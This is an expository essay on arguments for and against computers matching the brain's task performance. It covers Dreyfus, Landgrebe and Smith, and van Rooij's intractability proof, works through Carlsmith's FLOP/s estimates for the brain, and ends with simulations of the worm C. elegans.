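For Penrose's proposal to undermine the claim that enough floating-point computation could match the brain's task performance, the collapse of superpositions must be uncomputable and must affect what people can do. No experiment has shown either.

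### Dreyfus on rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus separated several assumptions behind the AI research of the time. One was that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its on-off switches. Another was that human behaviour can be formalised, or expressed as rules that a computer could follow, whether or not people follow those rules themselves. Dreyfus rejected both assumptions, but he saw that the second could be true even if the first was false. In much the same way, a computer could replicate what the brain does even if the brain is not a computer.

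Dreyfus's main argument against formalisation was that rules do not determine when to apply them. For example, a driver knows to stop at red lights, but also to go through one when a police officer waves the traffic on. We could add a rule for police officers, but it would need its own exceptions, such as for someone in a police costume. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and practised skills, which let them see what matters in a situation without consulting a list of facts.

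Dreyfus's remark that planets do not solve differential equations argues against the idea that the brain goes through a series of operations. In the passage that Topper quotes, Dreyfus discusses texture gradients, the way pebbles on a beach look smaller and more tightly packed further away, which helps us judge distance. He thinks that insisting the brain must perform operations to use this cue is as absurd as insisting that planets must solve equations to orbit. He adds that a slide rule does not go through a digital computer's steps to find a square root. But a computer can still find the square root, just as it can calculate an orbit.

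Topper rejects a more worrying conclusion that the remark might seem to support: if the brain produces intelligent behaviour without computing it, the brain's existence might be no evidence of how much computation such behaviour requires. He thinks this overestimates nature. We can calculate an orbit faster than the planet completes it, so the planet's motion is not an unusually efficient way to get the answer. A soap film seems to solve a hard problem when it finds the shape with the smallest area, but when the problem is difficult enough, it often settles into a shape with a larger area. These examples make it less likely that the brain has an enormous natural advantage over computers, but they don't show how large F is.

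Dreyfus's argument is strongest against the programs he knew best, which relied on written-down facts about the world and rules for using them. It is much weaker against a brain simulation or a trained neural network, because the programmers specify how to update voltages or weights and do not have to list the occasions when a driver may go through a red light. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations describing an analog brain. He objected that it would then be processing information about the brain's physics and chemistry instead of the information that the brain processes. That difference may matter to a psychologist, but it does not affect the claim that enough computation could match the brain's task performance.

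In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus accepted that his objection to explicit rules did not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would learn to generalise as people do unless they shared much of our bodies and needs. By then, he mainly doubted whether people could find a computation that matched human abilities, rather than whether one could exist.

### Nicolelis and Cicurel on electromagnetic fields

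The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that no Turing machine, however powerful, could simulate the brain. In their theory, spikes generate electromagnetic fields across the brain, and these fields influence when neurons fire, which makes the brain partly digital and partly analog. They argue that a digital machine cannot capture the analog part, and that the equations for so many interacting elements have no exact solution.

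A simulation does not need an exact solution, because it can work in small time steps, as the program for the leaky neuron does. Engineers routinely calculate electromagnetic fields this way when they design antennas. The fields can be approximated even though they are continuous, for the same reasons that voltages can.

If the fields do affect task performance, a simulation may have to include them, which would increase F. Dividing a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres into cells a tenth of a millimetre wide gives 1.2 billion cells. If each cell takes 1,000 FLOPs to update and the program updates them all 1,000 times a second, simulating the fields would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly what a dozen V100 processors can do. Finer detail would require more computation, but Nicolelis and Cicurel would need to show that no finite amount of detail is enough.

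### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The entrepreneur and scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first published their case against human-level AI in 2022. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, still hold that it is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their colleague William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, reconstructs the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). Its main steps are:

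1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. It is therefore impossible to build such a machine.

A complex system, in their sense, has parts that depend on each other, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and behaves differently depending on its history and context. In a review, Simon (2023) writes that the argument depends on the claim that AI systems cannot adequately model such systems.

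A later essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), bases this claim on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. The essay's example, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that is not ergodic. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds and so loses about 5 percent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000 because of a few very lucky players, while a typical player has about 50 cents.

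Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic and irregular. The usual mathematical guarantees for machine learning depend on a system receiving the same kind of data in use as in training. People keep producing new situations, so good results on past data do not guarantee good results later.

However, the lack of a guarantee does not show that a system will fail. AI systems have produced proofs that no human had found, so they can at least sometimes go beyond their training data. Non-ergodicity does not prevent simulation either. A program can simulate Peters's gamble with a random number and one multiplication per round, even though the average across players is a poor guide to any one player's result.

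#### Could anyone obtain the model?

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is physical. They say that a simulation based on quantum mechanics would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and a description of the environment, and that no one could obtain these. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the right equations and starting conditions, and they write that their view is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle. Although they talk of mathematical impossibility, their argument is therefore mainly about whether we could find those equations and starting conditions.

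Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open, changing environment. But a human brain cannot predict its environment either, and they acknowledge that the brain can respond well to situations it has not been prepared for. A simulation that reproduced those responses would have the same ability.

Rapaport accepts, for the sake of argument, that the brain is a complex system, but thinks the remaining steps of Landgrebe and Smith's argument fail. Their argument depends on the claim that no mathematics could ever model complex systems, but he thinks they support only the weaker claim that no currently known mathematics can. They cite distinguished physicists who doubted that such mathematics was possible, and say that it would take an advance greater than the invention of calculus, but neither point proves that it is impossible.

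Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be so accurate. People act on incomplete knowledge and make mistakes, so a machine only has to come within the range of human ability. A self-driving car, for instance, could match human drivers and still have accidents. Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. But errors grow exponentially in any chaotic system, without necessarily making a simulation's answers worse.

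In an earlier exchange, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compared a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast in *Why machines do not understand*. The comparison raises the more useful question of whether a partial emulation could be good enough for the task. They think that intelligence requires the whole system to work, because intoxication and disease disrupt thought even when they affect only part of the brain. These disruptions show that the brain relies on the affected part, but a different system might not need a copy of it.

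### Is learning from human data intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation. It follows that some algorithm behaves as people do. They argue that no one could find it, or even a rough approximation to it, by learning from data about human behaviour.

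They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples as she likes. Each example consists of a situation and something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, |B| is the number of possible behaviours, and |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in that situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, so her program has to do slightly better than that. The required margin, ε(n), can shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, though no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

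van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of n. If it doubled with each extra binary digit, for example, a description of 100 digits would take about 10³⁰ steps. Like most results of this kind, theirs depends on unproven but widely believed assumptions about which problems are hard.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. The solver could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones.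 If the program did better than guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is probably none. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues infer that it cannot exist.

They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys", which seem human-like in casual tests but differ from people in exponentially many situations. If they are right, forecasters who expect training to produce human-level AI have a serious problem. But their argument does not contradict the replication claim, because the proof is about whether anyone can find a suitable program, and it allows for one that exists and runs quickly.

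*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the proof changes the problem halfway through. Dr. Ingenia's task is to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on examples from almost any source, as long as a computer can generate them efficiently. A method that worked well on human behaviour might fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance and so not solve that puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

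The same reasoning would show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, although they do. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Guerzhoy points out that these tasks are learnable because the data have structure, and human behaviour has structure too. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method can also be well suited to one kind of data, as some neural networks are to images.

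Defenders of the proof might respond that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones designed to scramble information so that nobody can work out the rule from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this response succeeds. People have little working memory, so they usually need pen and paper to follow a complicated algorithm, and a record of their intermediate steps could make the algorithm much easier to learn. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. To prove that it isn't, someone would have to describe human-like behaviour in precise mathematical terms and show that no learning method suits it.

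Guerzhoy later added an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If this were intractable for any physical process, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This is a reason to doubt the broad claim that making human-like minds is intractable. It is less relevant to Dr. Ingenia's task, since evolution did not work by learning from examples of human behaviour.

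## How many operations would be enough

A builder can work out how many bricks would replace the steel bridge in Carlsmith's analogy, even though the bridge contains none. Carlsmith uses two methods to make a similar estimate for the brain. In the mechanistic method, he estimates the FLOP/s needed to model what the brain's parts contribute to task performance. In the functional method, he starts from an artificial system that does the work of one part of the brain and scales up to the whole. He also tries to set an upper limit using the brain's energy consumption. Unlike the first two methods, this one needs extra premises if the brain does not perform anything like FLOPs.

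### Counting spikes and neurons

The mechanistic method has to leave out most of the brain's biology, because simulating every molecule would take an enormous amount of computation. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect task performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that receives and sends the right signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He separately estimates the computation needed to model the effect of a spike at a synapse, whether a neuron fires, learning, and all other kinds of signal.

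The synapse budget starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Many earlier estimates were higher because they assumed neurons fire 10 or even 100 times a second. Carlsmith's lower rate rests mainly on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that the brain's energy supply allows neurons in the cortex about 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

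In the simplest model, each of these events costs one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs to model this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs as his high figure, which leaves some room for other complications. The range is therefore

- low: 10¹³ spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
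- high: 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 100 FLOPs = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, before multiplying by the number of FLOPs per update. The way a programmer organises the calculation can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more, even if the assumptions about how synapses work stay the same.

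Deciding when neurons fire takes roughly as much computation as processing the spikes that reach their synapses. There are at least 1,000 synapses for every neuron, but an average synapse receives at most about one spike per second, while a program typically updates a neuron's voltage 1,000 times per second. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier needs 5 FLOPs per millisecond, or 5,000 FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ neurons need 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

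Eugene Izhikevich's model of a neuron takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond and reproduces firing patterns that simpler models cannot, such as gradual slowing under a constant input. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the ion channels, takes about 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond. Running it for every neuron would require 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers more than is needed to match the brain's task performance. His estimates for neuron firing range from 10¹³ FLOP/s, based on a very simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

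For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. Simple rules that adjust a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per adjustment. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Other changes are too rare to add much computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of the spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks. However, nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

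He adds nothing for the remaining signals, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each one took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would only double. Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss, because they pass current continuously and a program might have to update them every millisecond. With even one electrical synapse for every thousand chemical ones, there could be as many updates as spikes.

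After rounding, the total estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimates for synapses, firing and learning have nearly the same range, but they are not independent. Carlsmith started with one FLOP per spike through a synapse, allowed up to 100 times as much for complications, and then noticed that this allowance would also cover many models of firing and learning.

### How complicated a single neuron is

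The models behind that estimate mostly treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real dendrites can combine inputs in more complicated ways before the signals reach the cell body, and some produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation is needed to model firing.

One argument that dendrites add little comes from their shape. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold. A point neuron costs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results:

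10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The branching neuron can perform more interesting computations with only 11 percent more arithmetic. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more places where branches combine than there are inputs, which limits the increase in arithmetic to a factor of about 11.

But this comparison counts operations for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's synapse budget counts them only for spikes. If each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, together they receive about one per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process in the simplest model. If the neuron also has 100 dendritic branches, and a program must compute a 10-FLOP nonlinear step for each branch every millisecond, the branches add 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond. In that case, dendrites could raise the low-end budget by a factor of several hundred or more.

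The most striking evidence for expensive neurons came in 2020, when David Beniaguev and his colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The neuron was a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cell with an elaborate dendritic tree. Accurate predictions took a network with seven layers and 128 channels in each layer. Carlsmith calculates the number of multiplications per millisecond as

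(1,278 × 35 × 128) + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9.2 million

where 1,278 is the number of synaptic inputs and 35 is the number of time steps that each layer takes in at once. An addition accompanies each multiplication, so the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage of the dendrite. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. They also thought someone would probably find a smaller network for the full model.

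*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model built from parts that resemble those of a real neuron, including slowly fading memories of past input. One version matches the spikes of a detailed layer 5 pyramidal cell model to the millisecond with a few thousand parameters, compared with millions in the earlier kind of network. If it uses each parameter about once per millisecond, as the earlier network does, a version with 5,000 parameters would take roughly 10,000 FLOPs per millisecond. The whole brain would then take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 2,000 times less than the estimate based on the earlier network.

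| Neuron model | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, without dendrites | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron (rough) | 10,000 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
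| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed model of a pyramidal cell (very rough) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

The figures in the last column are too high for the more elaborate models, because most neurons in the brain are not pyramidal cells. About 80 percent are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Modeling each of them as an Expressive Leaky Memory neuron would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, only slightly above Carlsmith's range.

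Both networks imitated another computer model, which may be wrong about real neurons. The size of the network needed to predict a neuron also doesn't measure how much useful work the neuron does. As Carlsmith points out, we might need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing neurons more directly by teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that their network could perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a lot of computation. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, is very sceptical that a neuron could perform such a task.

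### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids these questions about neurons by looking at what a piece of the nervous system achieves. The retina suits it well because researchers can control the light that enters and record the spikes that leave through the optic nerve. Hans Moravec's estimate of 1988 began with his experience of robot vision, in which detecting an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Moravec assigned a patch of the visual field to each one and allowed for ten detections per second, since people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that:

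10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

He then had to scale up from the retina to the brain, and the answer depends heavily on how one compares their sizes.

| Basis of comparison | Brain relative to retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ |
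| Number of synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |

Moravec scaled by mass and volume and arrived at 10¹⁴. He argued that counting neurons would be misleading because those in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written extensively about brain emulation, preferred to count neurons because the retina and the cortex have different structures. Scaling from one to the other is the weak step in the method, because the retina has fewer feedback connections than the cortex and probably changes less with experience. A cubic millimetre of cortex may therefore do much more than a cubic millimetre of retina, or much less.

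The starting figure is also uncertain, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks from 2017 and 2019 that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Extended to the whole retina, they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But predicting exact spikes may be much harder than giving the rest of the brain the visual information it needs, so Carlsmith treats these results as only weak evidence that his main range is too low.

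### A ceiling from energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information anything can erase with that much power. An operation erases information if its inputs can't be recovered from its output. The sum 12, for example, does not reveal whether the inputs were 7 and 5 or 8 and 4. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy into the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

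1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ erased bits per second. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² because it uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. That value comes from using the base-10 logarithm of 2 where the formula requires the natural logarithm, so the lower limit is correct.

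An 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the machine saves one of the inputs. If the brain performed ordinary FLOPs of this kind, it could perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ per second, and a computer would need no more than that to do the same work.

But this argument fails if the brain works in some other way. Carlsmith extends the bridge analogy to explain why. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. If it is steel, the builders may have needed hardly any mortar, so you cannot work out from the amount they used how many bricks would replace it.

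To get from erased bits to a sufficient number of FLOP/s, one needs two more premises:

1. On average, the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit.
2. On average, one FLOP is enough to capture what matters about such an operation.

Together they imply that 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough, since the brain could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ such operations per second.

Two physicists gave Carlsmith reasons to accept the first premise. Jess Riedel said that perception discards much of the information it receives. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to extract a simple answer, such as whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Jared Kaplan said that computing systems seldom do much with a bit before they erase it. In theory, however, any computation can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping enough information to run backwards, which takes modestly more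 time and memory. For example, an adder that outputs the sum, 12, and one of its inputs, 7, has lost no information, because the other input must have been 5. Christiano noted that if useful mechanisms of this kind had evolved, brains might have relied on them from the start.

The brain's hardware provides a stronger argument for a ceiling. To perform more than 7 × 10²¹ operations per second on 20 watts, the brain would need operations that release less than kT ln 2 of energy each. The mechanisms we know about release far more. One molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, provides about 25 kT, and a typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it relies on diffusion, which always wastes energy. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to accomplish as much as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules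 per second, which would put the ceiling at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. As Carlsmith observes, an argument like this hardly needs Landauer's principle, since it infers how much work the brain can do directly from how much energy it uses.

The second premise is harder to support from physics. Carlsmith notes that a process can use very little energy and still take many FLOPs to model, as when neurotransmitter diffuses across a synapse. The premise is plausible only if a modeller can replace most such processes with short formulas. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but mainly because several experts were confident of this and his other methods give lower numbers.

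Some writers skip these premises and treat FLOPs as something the brain performs. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, credit the human brain with 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and use Landauer's principle to conclude that it may be up to 79 percent efficient. At 20 watts, this would mean about 850 erased bits per FLOP. Sandberg instead used a simple neuron model that loses about one bit of information per spike, or 10¹¹ bits per second for the whole brain, and concluded that the brain is about 11 orders of magnitude short of perfect efficiency. The results differ so much because the authors disagree about what counts as an operation, which Landauer's principle does not determine.

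An estimate based on communication also depends on the brain resembling a computer. The research group AI Impacts used spikes crossing synapses as a measure of how quickly the brain moves information. In eight supercomputers, it found a fairly constant ratio between how quickly the machines move information and their FLOP/s. Its page *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies that ratio to the brain and gives an estimate of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio.

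### Why "the brain's FLOP/s" has no single value

Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" into four groups:

- the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks in any way at all;
- the FLOP/s needed to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's;
- the FLOP/s needed by a system that some specified engineering or training effort could find;
- a figure based on some other analogy with the computers that people build.

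The first concept is clear, but studying the brain, like studying the old bridge, cannot reveal the minimum number of operations. Sandberg points out that a person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds. The third concept depends on the search method. Carlsmith thinks the fourth either turns into one of the first two or raises similar problems.

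Estimating how many FLOP/s it would take to emulate a brain requires deciding how closely the model must resemble it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The number of FLOP/s depends on the level the modeller chooses.

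We can test a method for estimating the brain's FLOP/s by applying it to a computer chip, whose FLOP/s we already know. Carlsmith tries a crude version of the mechanistic method on the V100 graphics processor, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because it takes thousands of transistors to perform one FLOP. Estimates based on counting synapses may be too high for the same reason. They could also be too low, if the modeller leaves out parts of the brain that matter.

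The number of operations a chip performs per second depends on how we describe the chip. We can describe the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in many home computers of the 1970s and 1980s, as about 3,500 transistors switching on and off, as a smaller number of logic gates, as a machine carrying out instructions, or as the program it is running, such as a game. At one million clock ticks per second, counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 3.5 billion operations per second. But each instruction takes at least two ticks, so the chip completes at most 500,000 instructions per second. None of these operations is a FLOP, because the 6502 has no floating-point circuits, and a program has to build each FLOP out of many simpler instructions.

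Imitating the 6502 chip at the wrong level takes a lot of computation. One simulation of its individual transistors ran at a thousandth of the chip's original speed on a computer with a one-gigahertz clock, so the computer's clock ticked about a million times for each simulated tick. Running the 6502's programs only requires imitating its instructions, which takes far less computation. Similarly, the useful level for replicating the brain's task performance is the one that needs the least computation while still giving good enough outputs.

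We can find that level for a chip in its designers' plans, but for a brain we have to discover it, and neuroscientists' methods may not be good enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, and they found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

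According to Carlsmith, the estimates in Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues give the range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which leaves out the single-molecule level. AI Impacts lists only the three levels that participants in the roadmap's workshop found most plausible: 10¹⁸ for networks of spiking neurons, 10²² for detailed electrical activity, and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cell's metabolism. These sources quote different parts of the same table, so their different figures do not reflect a disagreement about how much computation a brain needs.

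The roadmap's estimate for even its lowest plausible level is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, partly because it counts operations for every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith also suspects an error in the calculation, since 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 steps per second is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸.

### The estimates in 2020 and since

Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's task performance. He gave a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He is not a neuroscientist, he found no consensus among neuroscientists, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more open than most to low estimates.

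He leaned towards the lower part of his range because he found the arguments for lower estimates more persuasive. Groups of neurons often seem to carry the same information. In one analysis, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions, so a program might be able to model the group instead of each cell. Some of this duplication probably compensates for unreliable neurons, which a digital computer does not have. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow cells that grow and maintain themselves on very little power, and engineers do not face the same constraints.

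The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron supports part of this conclusion. Beniaguev's network was the best evidence for a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a smaller model, greatly weakens that evidence. However, if every pyramidal cell needs as much detail as the smaller model includes, the estimate is still between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the model does not show that 10¹⁵ is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful emulation must include.

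More recent papers mostly use the older numbers as conventions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and points out that any such figure is a translation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten. It calls this a unit of reference and does not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of connections between processors, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. This is the main change since 2020. By Carlsmith's figures, ten V100 GPUs can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but each holds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would therefore take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. A system that performs the same tasks without copying the brain's synapses might need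 much less memory.

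## What brain models and AI systems have shown

Brain simulations and AI systems both provide evidence on whether arithmetic can match the brain's task performance. Simulating a nervous system neuron by neuron tests whether the equations used capture what neurons contribute to behaviour. AI systems that are not designed to copy the brain test the claim about performance more directly, because that claim concerns only outputs.

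### Simulated nervous systems

#### A worm with 300 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, which they had pieced together from several animals. No model yet reproduces everything the worm does, but the obstacle is not computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware can easily run a simulation of the worm.

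OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the body, but as of 2018 the body sent no signals back, so the worm could not respond to its surroundings. The project also lacked measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, so it used values from other species.

A 2024 model called BAAIWorm closes this loop. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much like a real one, and it moves forward less well if the modellers remove its synapses. The modellers chose the connection strengths to reproduce recorded brain activity, so the model matches that activity partly by design. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour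 rather than a complete digital twin of the worm.

In 2024, Quilee Simeon and his colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data divided the prediction error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting activity for roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks do not simulate the worm's body or predict its behaviour.

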